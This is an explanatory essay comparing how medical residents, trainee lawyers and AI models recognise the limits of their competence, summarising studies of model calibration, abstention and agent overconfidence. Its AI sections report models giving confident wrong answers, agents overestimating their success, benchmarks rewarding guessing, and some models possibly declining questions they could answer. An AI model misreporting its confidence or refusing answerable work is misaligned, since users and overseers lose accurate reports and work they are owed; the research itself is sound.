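Another surgical resident's story is harder to classify. As an intern, she noticed that a patient's drain had come out and told nobody. The drain was there to control a serious infection, and the next morning a furious chief resident woke her with a phone call. The patient was fine. It is unclear from her account whether she had understood the danger. If she had not, she needed to learn what the drain was for, or at least to have a rule that interns report every lost drain. Teaching her about drains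 would not have helped if she understood the danger but was afraid to bother someone.

A hospital could distinguish these failures by asking residents, shortly after a shift, how sure they had been about the decisions they made alone. Residents would be more likely to answer honestly if their assessors never saw the answers. Residents who were confident in decisions that turned out to be wrong had failed to notice a limit, and they need more knowledge, as well as feedback on where their confidence is misplaced. If residents were unsure but did not call, they had noticed the limit, and the hospital needs to make it easier for them to ask for help.

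In their review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018) found that trainees are more willing to seek support from supervisors who are approachable and available and who say clearly when they want a call. Supervisors discourage calls by being impatient, mentioning how busy they are or complaining about earlier calls. The supervisor's manner may matter only when it is not obvious whether to call. This fits the evidence on must-call lists, which settle the clear cases with a rule. Jansen and colleagues recommend that supervisors talk regularly with residents about when to ask for help, because the Amsterdam residents said such conversations were very rare.

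Hospitals could also let residents call a senior doctor who has no part in assessing them. Residents would risk less by asking, but the committee that has to judge their discernment would not know about the calls. As a compromise, the hospital could tell the committee about the calls, and the committee could count sensible requests in the resident's favour. But residents would have to believe that these requests counted in their favour, and they might start making unnecessary calls to look humble.

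Neither arrangement helps trainees who do not know they are in trouble. In the Chicago interviews, trainees deciding whether to go beyond their usual limits asked themselves whether they could do the task, whether they had to, whether they wanted to and whether it was safe. Only the more advanced trainees also asked, "Am I missing something?" Novices can learn to ask this too, but they may not yet know enough to tell what they have missed.

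### Does closer supervision solve the problem?

If the attending is in the room, the resident does not have to decide whether to call for help, and the attending may spot problems the resident has missed. In 2018 Finn and colleagues published a randomized trial of this idea on a general medical service at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to a summary by Ciarkowski. Twenty-two attendings each worked under two arrangements, in random order, over nine months.

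PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019) describes two levels of supervision. Under both, the attending directly supervised the care of newly admitted patients. With standard supervision, residents did morning rounds on their own for patients already in the hospital and discussed those patients with the attending later in the day. With increased supervision, the attending joined the residents for the whole round.

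| | Standard supervision | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time spent discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

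The error rate was 15% lower with the attending present, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). With 1,259 patients, the trial was too small to show whether closer supervision affects safety. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range from about a third fewer errors to a tenth more. The effects on the trainees were clearer, although few senior residents answered the survey.

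The trial also compared good supervision with even more supervision. The attendings checked each patient on admission, when the diagnosis is probably least certain, and were available if the residents wanted help. The results provide little evidence about a hospital where a first-year resident is alone at night and the attending is asleep at home.

The interns spoke about 14% less with the attending present, so the attending heard less of their reasoning and perhaps fewer of their doubts. For a committee that wants to know whether a resident can work alone, this may matter as much as the error rate. Close observation can also affect performance. A paediatric resident told Kshetrapal and colleagues that he could have stitched a fairly simple cut alone, but he became less confident with the attending "hovering", and the attending soon took over. The attending may have concluded that the resident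 was not ready.

An attending who watches everything a resident does never finds out whether the resident would have called for help. Supervisors can find out by staying nearby but out of the room, letting the resident examine the patient and commit to a plan, and then checking the patient themselves. They would still catch many of the same mistakes and would learn which ones the resident had already been worried about.

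## Supervised practice in law and the duty to refuse work

Law seems well suited to letting trainees commit to an answer and then checking it, because a senior lawyer can read a trainee's court document before anyone relies on it. This is easier than examining a patient a second time. Yet legal regulators depend mainly on a written duty that lawyers not take on work they are not competent to do, and largely leave lawyers to judge when that duty applies.

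### Three versions of the duty

Under the SRA's *Statement of solicitor competence*, solicitors in England and Wales should work within the limits of their competence, admit when work is beyond them, recognize their mistakes and know when to seek expert advice. They should also judge their own strengths and limitations accurately and spot issues outside their expertise.

The SQE tests would-be solicitors against this statement, but it gives them little chance to show that they can recognize work beyond their competence. The first stage has 360 multiple-choice questions and no deductions for wrong answers, so candidates do best to guess when unsure. In the second stage, they do practical tasks, such as interviewing a client and drafting documents, and cannot earn marks by declining a task.

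Barristers have a more direct duty to refuse. Under the Bar Standards Board's Handbook, they must not accept a case if they lack the competence or experience to handle it. Under the board's Professional Statement, which describes what barristers should be able to do from their first day in practice, they should accept only work that they *believe* they are competent to do. An overconfident barrister can therefore follow the Professional Statement while breaking the Handbook rule. The board can enforce the stricter rule afterwards, but a barrister deciding whether to take a case can rely only on their own belief about their competence.

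Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs, and Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to refuse a case if taking it would break the rules. But the official comments on Rule 1.1 let a lawyer enter a wholly new field after enough study, or by working with a lawyer who already knows it. American lawyers therefore have to judge both what they know now and what they can learn in time. Judging what they can learn may be harder. The students who heard a lecture on art history learned a good deal from it but overestimated how much.

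None of these rules states how sure a lawyer must be before accepting a case, and none lists specific events that require calling someone senior, as many hospitals' rules do.

After lawyers qualify, regulators also rely heavily on what they say about their own competence. Solicitors Journal's *Q&A with the SRA* suggests that solicitors in small practices could reflect on their strengths and weaknesses and perhaps discuss them informally with colleagues. The article adds that most people are aware that their knowledge has limits, but they may not know where those limits are. When the SRA has concerns about a firm's competence, it asks the firm to explain how it ensures that its staff are competent. The firm must also declare that its staff have the knowledge and skills they need, or that it has dealt with the problem.

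### Who supervises new lawyers

Would-be solicitors can spend their two years of qualifying work experience in up to four organizations, including student law clinics. A solicitor or the organization's compliance officer confirms how long the trainee worked there, that the trainee had a chance to develop some of the skills in the competence statement, and that no concerns arose about the trainee's character. Neither has to confirm that the trainee became competent.

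Solicitor apprentices combine a paid legal job with part-time study, usually for about six years if they start straight after school. This gives employers much longer to find out whether an apprentice asks for help at the right time, but apprentices must still pass the SQE to qualify.

The training of pupil barristers is closer to entrustment. In the non-practising period, or "first six", they watch their supervisor and practise research and drafting. In the practising period, or "second six", they can take their own cases under supervision. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) summarizes the rules. Supervisors must have suitable training, give the pupil a training programme and keep records of progress. Nobody may sign off either period until the pupil meets the required standards, which under the Professional Statement include recognizing the limits of one's competence.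 Pupils also take a professional ethics assessment, according to the Bar Standards Board.

The Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers, asked pupils about their supervision and received 143 replies, a response rate of 30%. Most were happy with their in-person supervision (69% very happy and 23% broadly happy), and 3% were unhappy. But pupils in their second six months reported much less contact with their supervisors.

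| | First six | Second six |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised at least daily, 2025 | 81% | 52% |
| Supervised at least daily, 2026 | 74% | 27% |
| Supervised mainly or entirely in person, 2026 | 80% | 27% |
| Positive about pupillage overall, 2026 | 86% | 55% |

Only 11 respondents in 2026 were in their second six, so 27% is three people, and the apparent fall since 2025 may be due to chance. One would also expect supervision to become less frequent as pupils advance. A bigger problem is that the survey covered how often pupils had supervision and how they felt about it, but not whether their supervisors read their drafts or gave accurate feedback. Pupils may be satisfied with their supervision even if their supervisor overlooks mistakes.

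### False citations in *Ayinde*

In the *Ayinde* case, a homeless man wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and asked a barrister to draft his legal arguments. She was in the second six months of pupillage, a barrister's supervised training, according to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers of the lawyer who later represented the law centre. She cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, when the law only allowed it to.

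On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. The law centre repeatedly asked the pupil for copies, but she never provided them. A month later she sent the law centre's paralegal a draft reply, said she was still learning, and asked whether the paralegal or her supervising solicitor could review it. The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. In the reply, the law centre called the false citations "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them.

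In April a judge ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. A week after that hearing, another barrister told a different court that documents the pupil had drafted for a separate case also cited nonexistent cases.

The High Court considered her conduct in June. She denied using AI for her research, but said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realizing it. The judges thought she had either deliberately included false cases or used AI tools and untruthfully denied it. They thought either would be contempt of court, but decided not to start proceedings. One reason was that she was extremely junior and "apparently operating outside her level of competence". Another was that contempt proceedings could not deal with possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her, signed off her pupillage and given her work.

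The pupil said that she had received little formal supervision in her first six months of pupillage and none in her second six, and that nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers disputed this. The court did not decide who was right, but asked the Bar Standards Board to look into her supervision, how she was given work and whether she was competent to do it. It also referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, partly over what he had done to check that she had enough experience.

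*Ayinde* is poor evidence about self-monitoring, because the court did not establish whether the pupil had failed to notice a problem or had been dishonest. It does clearly show that a second lawyer's check failed, whatever happened inside her chambers. The law centre did not usually verify barristers' citations because it relied on their expertise, but in this case it was relying on someone still in training. When the pupil finally asked for a review, the solicitor changed only the pronouns.

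The opponent's check was the one that worked, because the council's solicitor had a good reason to look up every case and did so. A lawyer who drafts a will or gives private advice has no opponent to check the work, and a mistake may not come to light for years.

In a second case that the court heard alongside *Ayinde*, the lawyer more clearly failed to notice the problem. A solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including a supposed decision by the judge who was considering the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not realized the cases were fake, even though he had the same duty of competence as other lawyers.

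### Teaching law students to monitor their learning

Law schools could try to develop students' self-knowledge before they take on clients. Gundlach and Santangelo tested this with 129 first-year students at Hofstra University in New York in *Teaching and Assessing Metacognition in Law School* (2019). They used "metacognition" to mean knowing which ways of studying work and changing one's approach when it fails, which is broader than noticing doubt about a particular answer.

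The students were in two civil procedure classes. In one, 77 students were taught about metacognition, met the professor individually after the first midterm exam and did extra practice questions. The other class, with 52 participants, had no such teaching. At the start and end of the semester, everyone filled in two standard questionnaires about how they think and study. They also described their study methods four times, and the researchers used these descriptions to sort the students into four categories, from "not engaging" to "developing".

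Neither standard questionnaire predicted exam results, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.12. This is consistent with Double's finding that people who say they monitor themselves well are not noticeably better at it. The researchers' categories predicted exam results somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.16, but law school admission test scores did better still, at 0.26.

Even the 0.16 partly reflects the method. Gundlach and Santangelo classified students who planned no changes after the first midterm by their marks, and put those who had scored below average in "not engaging". Nobody in that category finished in the top half of the class, but sorting by marks made that likely.

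The teaching led students to report using more active study methods, such as testing themselves on practice problems, but students who reported more of these did no better on the final exam. The two classes did not differ in how their questionnaire scores changed or in their final categories. This does not prove that the teaching failed. Both classes had to keep describing and reviewing their study methods, which may itself have helped. The classes also had different professors, and many students gave too little information at the end for the researchers to categorize them.

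In *An Empirical Study of the Relationship Between Metacognitive Skills...*, Gundlach and Santangelo (2024) followed up with students in their final semester. Students with stronger metacognitive skills did better in the bar preparation course and had higher grades overall. The researchers also found signs that students taught these skills in their first year were still using them, but found no direct relationship between metacognitive skills and passing the bar exam.

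They argue that the skills help indirectly, because students with better grades were more likely to pass the bar. That is possible, but the effect could be very small. Suppose metacognitive skills correlate with grades at 0.3, grades correlate with bar results at 0.5, and the skills help only by raising grades. The skills would then correlate with bar results at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which researchers could easily miss in a modest study. The same findings could arise if capable students simply tend to have both better study habits and better grades.

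Neither study tested whether students could tell which legal problems were beyond them, and a student who plans their revision well may still accept a case they should refuse.

### Can a duty make lawyers notice their limits?

A duty to refuse work can deter only those lawyers who realize that a case is too difficult for them. The Australian legal magazine LSJ points out that lawyers new to a field may not know enough to tell whether a matter is straightforward or needs an expert. Law students predict their grades poorly, and practising lawyers make overconfident forecasts about their cases, which suggests that this is a real problem.

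Tougher penalties are a crude solution because they also deter lawyers who judge their competence accurately. Suppose a case is worth 10 units to a lawyer, Lewis, and the penalty for mishandling it is 100 units. Lewis will take the case if the chance of mishandling it seems to be below 10%. The true chance is 30%, but Lewis puts it at 5% and accepts. The penalty would have to exceed 200 units to make Lewis refuse, and it would then also deter a lawyer who correctly estimates a 6% chance of failure. If regulators discover only some of the failures, the penalty has to be larger still.

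The High Court similarly doubted a tax tribunal's suggestion that people who use AI tools for legal research could ask the tools not to answer when unsure. The judges did not think this would materially reduce the risk, and said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source.

Researchers do not appear to have measured how often lawyers turn down work beyond their competence, whether the duty to refuse it makes them do so more often, or whether closer supervision of trainees leads to better results for clients. They cannot answer these questions from disciplinary cases, which leave out lawyers who refused work and mistakes that nobody found.

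The best defence of the duty is that it makes refusal legitimate. Trainees in other professions often hesitate to ask a supervisor for help because they fear looking incompetent. A trainee solicitor can point out that the SRA counts seeking guidance and admitting that work is too difficult as part of competence. The duty matters even more for barristers, because the cab-rank rule normally obliges self-employed barristers to take suitable cases in their field, and lack of competence is one of the accepted reasons to refuse.

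Pupils who are allowed to refuse work may still be reluctant to do so if they need the money. The median pupil in the Bar Council's survey expected to finish pupillage £50,000 to £59,999 in debt. Asking for help also achieves little if nobody has to respond properly. The pupil in *Ayinde* eventually said that she was still learning and asked for a review, but nobody at the law centre looked up the cases. The High Court concluded that guidance alone was insufficient and called for practical measures from regulators, heads of chambers and managing partners. In future hearings of this kind, it will ask whether the profession's leaders have fulfilled their responsibilities.

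## What AI systems can tell about their own limits

Asking an AI tool not to answer when unsure, as the tax tribunal suggested, can help only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers can test this much as they test people, by asking a language model how likely it is to be right, or letting it decline to answer, and then checking the results. These tests measure behaviour, so they don't depend on whether a model has any insight into its own workings.

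The difference between self-assessment and self-monitoring also applies to models. A model learns mostly from text written before it existed, so if someone asks how good it is at tax law, its reply may describe older models. Its estimate of whether it can answer a particular tax question can at least reflect that question. The main studies therefore focus on particular questions and tasks.

### Estimating the chance of a right answer

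In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company Anthropic to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. They set the target for each estimate by having the model answer the trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was about 67%.

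The researchers measured resolution with AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than one it cannot. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On new trivia questions, the largest model scored 0.86 and its estimates were well calibrated, but estimating was harder in other subjects.

| Questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
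|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the resolution carried over to new subjects, but calibration mostly did not. After training on trivia, the model was usually underconfident elsewhere. After the broader training, which still excluded the school maths problems, it was overconfident on them. People's calibration also improves more on the task they practise than on others.

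A model could do well on these tests just by identifying which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had learned from different text, using trivia questions that only one model got right. Each model's estimates averaged 46% to 48% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other did. The estimates therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the difference of about 6 points is small. An estimate based on general difficulty is still useful, though it will miss gaps in knowledge that are specific to one model.

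The estimates also responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%.

### Predicting success at whole tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. All the models overestimated how many they would solve, but most gave higher estimates to the tasks they could do. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their chances, although Anthropic's Claude models became steadily less overconfident. The chance of success is harder to judge for an AI agent, a model that works through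 a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and editing code, because it may go wrong at any step.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would on average earn nothing, the same as declining them all. The model received the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next.

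Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it went on, about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

The models whose profits rose most gained mainly by declining more contracts, and had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Declining at random would have earned them nothing, so their estimates must already have contained useful information that overconfidence had kept them from using. Clark, the imaginary resident, would benefit from calibration feedback in the same way. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success is right to accept a contract on these terms, and goes wrong only because its true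 chance is lower.

In the last experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software problems, with up to 70 actions for each, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, so their estimates at first got better at distinguishing those problems from the ones they would fail. But their confidence then gradually rose on the problems they would fail, and their estimates became worse at distinguishing the two than they had been at the start. Models that reason at length before they act did no better than the others.

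In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model tried to solve a software problem, and other copies estimated its chance of success. They made their estimates before the attempt (when they could read the code but not run it), at three points during it, and afterward, when they reviewed the finished code change. The 100 problems were harder than those in Barkan's study.

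| Model | Problems solved | Estimate 25% of the way through | 50% | 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex (OpenAI) | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much on problems the agent solved as on those it failed, so the decline doesn't show a growing awareness of trouble. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped good work as well as bad. The copies that reviewed the finished code were again very confident.

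Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 problems, any of these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. On one problem where the solution failed, the copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, a technical setting that the agent would have to know exactly. The copy that had seen the solution estimated 82%.

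Claude's confidence rose during the work in Barkan's experiment and fell in Kaddour's. The two studies used different versions of Claude and different problems, and in Barkan's study the agent rated its own progress. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This made all three models less overconfident, but GPT's estimates fell about equally on the problems it had solved (11 points) and those it had failed (12 points). Claude's fell by 8 points on its successes and 16 on its failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. That would be an improvement in resolution, but the differences were not statistically significant. In one case where the fix failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working, while the reviewer looking for bugs found that another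 part of the program would still leave out the result and gave it 25%.

### Does confidence affect whether a model answers?

Just as a trainee can be unsure and still not call for help, a model's confidence might predict its errors without affecting whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four stages in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

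Researchers first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen option, after correcting for overconfidence using a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, much as Eva and Regehr had let people defer questions.

GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. Its implicit confidence threshold was about 77%, the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstention fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for every 10-point increase in confidence. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the general difficulty of the question did.

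The 77% probably depends partly on the instructions. GPT-4o was told, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When it had to answer everything, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and left 566 unanswered, so it lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones. In an exam that takes off one mark for each error, abstaining would have lowered its score from 274 to 166. It would have raised the score only if the penalty were about 1.5 marks or more.

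GPT-4o also relied only loosely on its confidence when deciding which questions to answer. The confidence measure separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, yet the answers GPT-4o chose to give were only 69% right, compared with 64% when it answered everything. Its accuracy would have been much higher if it had strictly answered only the questions it was most confident about.

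In the third stage, the researchers changed a model's confidence to see whether this changed how often it abstained. This required access to the model's internal activity, so they used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. They recorded its activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the average difference between the two. Then they added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

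This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but it is not conclusive. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The difference they added may therefore have reflected a tendency to choose the abstain option as well as confidence in the answer. Their estimate that about two-thirds of the effect worked through confidence has the same weakness, because they counted a lower probability of abstaining as higher confidence.

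Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated level, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models' abstention depended on both the stated level and their own earlier confidence. But the instructions that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. Users therefore cannot assume that asking a model not to answer when unsure will have any effect.

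### Models of autumn 2026

All the models in these experiments are now old. The best evidence on current models comes from the test of factual knowledge introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Scores run from −100 to 100. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the test on new models as they come out.

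When the test began, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current leader is Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, which scores 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version that omits questions that had become too easy.

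Most of Claude's improvement comes from knowing more. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its score of 67 means that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it does not get right. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was less restrained than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, compared with 63.6%. These changes cancelled out, so the two models' scores were level.

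Other companies' models have become more restrained in answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered wrongly on 51% of the questions it did not get right, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also got 4 percentage points more questions right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have cut the rate of wrong answers, measured the same way, to 4%.

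A model that declined every question would give no wrong answers, so a low rate of wrong answers doesn't by itself show good self-monitoring. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, which it could achieve by declining most questions. The Gemini models score below Fable 5.2 overall and give so few wrong answers that they can't be getting more than about two-thirds of the questions right. They may know less than Fable 5.2, or they may decline questions they could have answered. To find out, the testers would have to make them guess, as Kumaran's team did with GPT-4o.

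Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a cautious model answers 60% of questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and declines the rest. If each error loses one point, it scores 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If each error loses four points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, the cautious model scores 52 and Fable 5.2 scores 31. A hospital might reasonably prefer the cautious model.

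The 2025 finding that leading models barely break even on hard factual questions no longer holds, and some now decline to answer nearly every question they would get wrong. It is less clear whether agents still overestimate their chances on long tasks. Barkan's and Kaddour's experiments included no models from autumn 2026, and declining a trivia question is much easier than foreseeing trouble 40 steps into a task. Newer agents could also look better calibrated just because they succeed more often, without judging themselves any better. An agent that always predicts a 75% chance of success is badly overconfident if it succeeds 25% of the time, but perfectly calibrated once it succeeds 75% of the time.

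### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question 30 times, get a fresh answer each time, and measure its chance of answering that question correctly. They can't do this with a medical resident or any other person. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models judged one of their answers more accurately when they saw five of them together, at least for questions with short answers. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, unless the question has several right answers.

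Agreement among answers is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it 30 times out of 30, and different models can share mistakes. When Kaddour's three models estimated their chances of success before starting work, they all made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A second opinion from another copy of a model, or even from another company's model, is therefore less informative than it seems. Repeating a task is also slow when each attempt takes an agent 15 minutes instead of a second.

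The social reasons that lead residents to hide their doubts mostly don't apply to AI models. A model has no career or standing among colleagues to protect, though training can produce a similar tendency if it rewards guesses and gives no credit for "I don't know". A bias toward their own work doesn't explain models' overconfidence either. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models' solutions, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about all the solutions.

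The hardest difference for a supervisor is that models are good and bad at unexpected things. People are uneven too, as Kahneman and Klein's weather forecasters were with rain and hail. But a senior doctor was once a first-year resident and knows roughly what first-year residents find difficult. If one can manage a complicated infection, the senior doctor can usually trust them with a simple one. With a model this kind of inference is riskier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a system with very broad abilities that are still uneven. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

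Supervisors also have little time to learn the pattern. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A firm that had learned over the summer how often Fable 5 guessed when it lacked the answer would have had to start again in September, when Fable 5.1 replaced it and guessed more often.

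## Training AI systems to abstain or stop

How often a model guesses depends partly on how its developers score it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and found that the vast majority give one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they favour models that guess.

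One of the benchmarks is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make things up. A model can learn spelling by predicting text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can correct this, but only if it gives the model an incentive to admit ignorance.

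### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the marking scheme. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same benchmark can then test whether a model guesses when errors carry no penalty and abstains when the penalty is high.

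They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so it looked like a step backwards. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

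The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response to stated penalties. It tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. The results may differ because it is easier to notice that you don't know an obscure fact than that your solution to a problem is wrong, or because the studies tested different models. In both studies, telling a model the penalty for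 an error was no substitute for training it.

Open rubrics also have a practical drawback, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the model also has to judge for itself how much an error would matter.

### A fixed penalty for wrong answers

Developers can use the same marks to train a model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each round has three steps:

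1. The model attempts the same question several times.
2. A program compares each answer with the known right answer and scores it.
3. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives four wrong answers and four "I don't know"s. If "I don't know" also scored −1, all eight attempts would score the same and the model would learn nothing. If it scores 0, it beats the average of −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. On an easier question, with six right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.625, so a score of 0 is below average and abstaining becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn when to abstain without anyone labelling the questions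 that are too hard for it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning with no credit for abstaining | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Examples labelled "I don't know" | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |

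For the third method, the researchers asked the model each training question 256 times and taught it to say "I don't know" to those it never got right. This model abstained about as often as the TruthRL model but was much worse at choosing which questions to abstain on. It gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so TruthRL's advantage did not come simply from abstaining more.

TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers implies that a model should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but the trained model did not always meet this threshold. On the hardest of the four question sets, it got 8% of the questions right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

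A penalty of 1 will also be unsuitable for many purposes. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. But the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of problems, and right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. A model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 10 is therefore the better choice of the two only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

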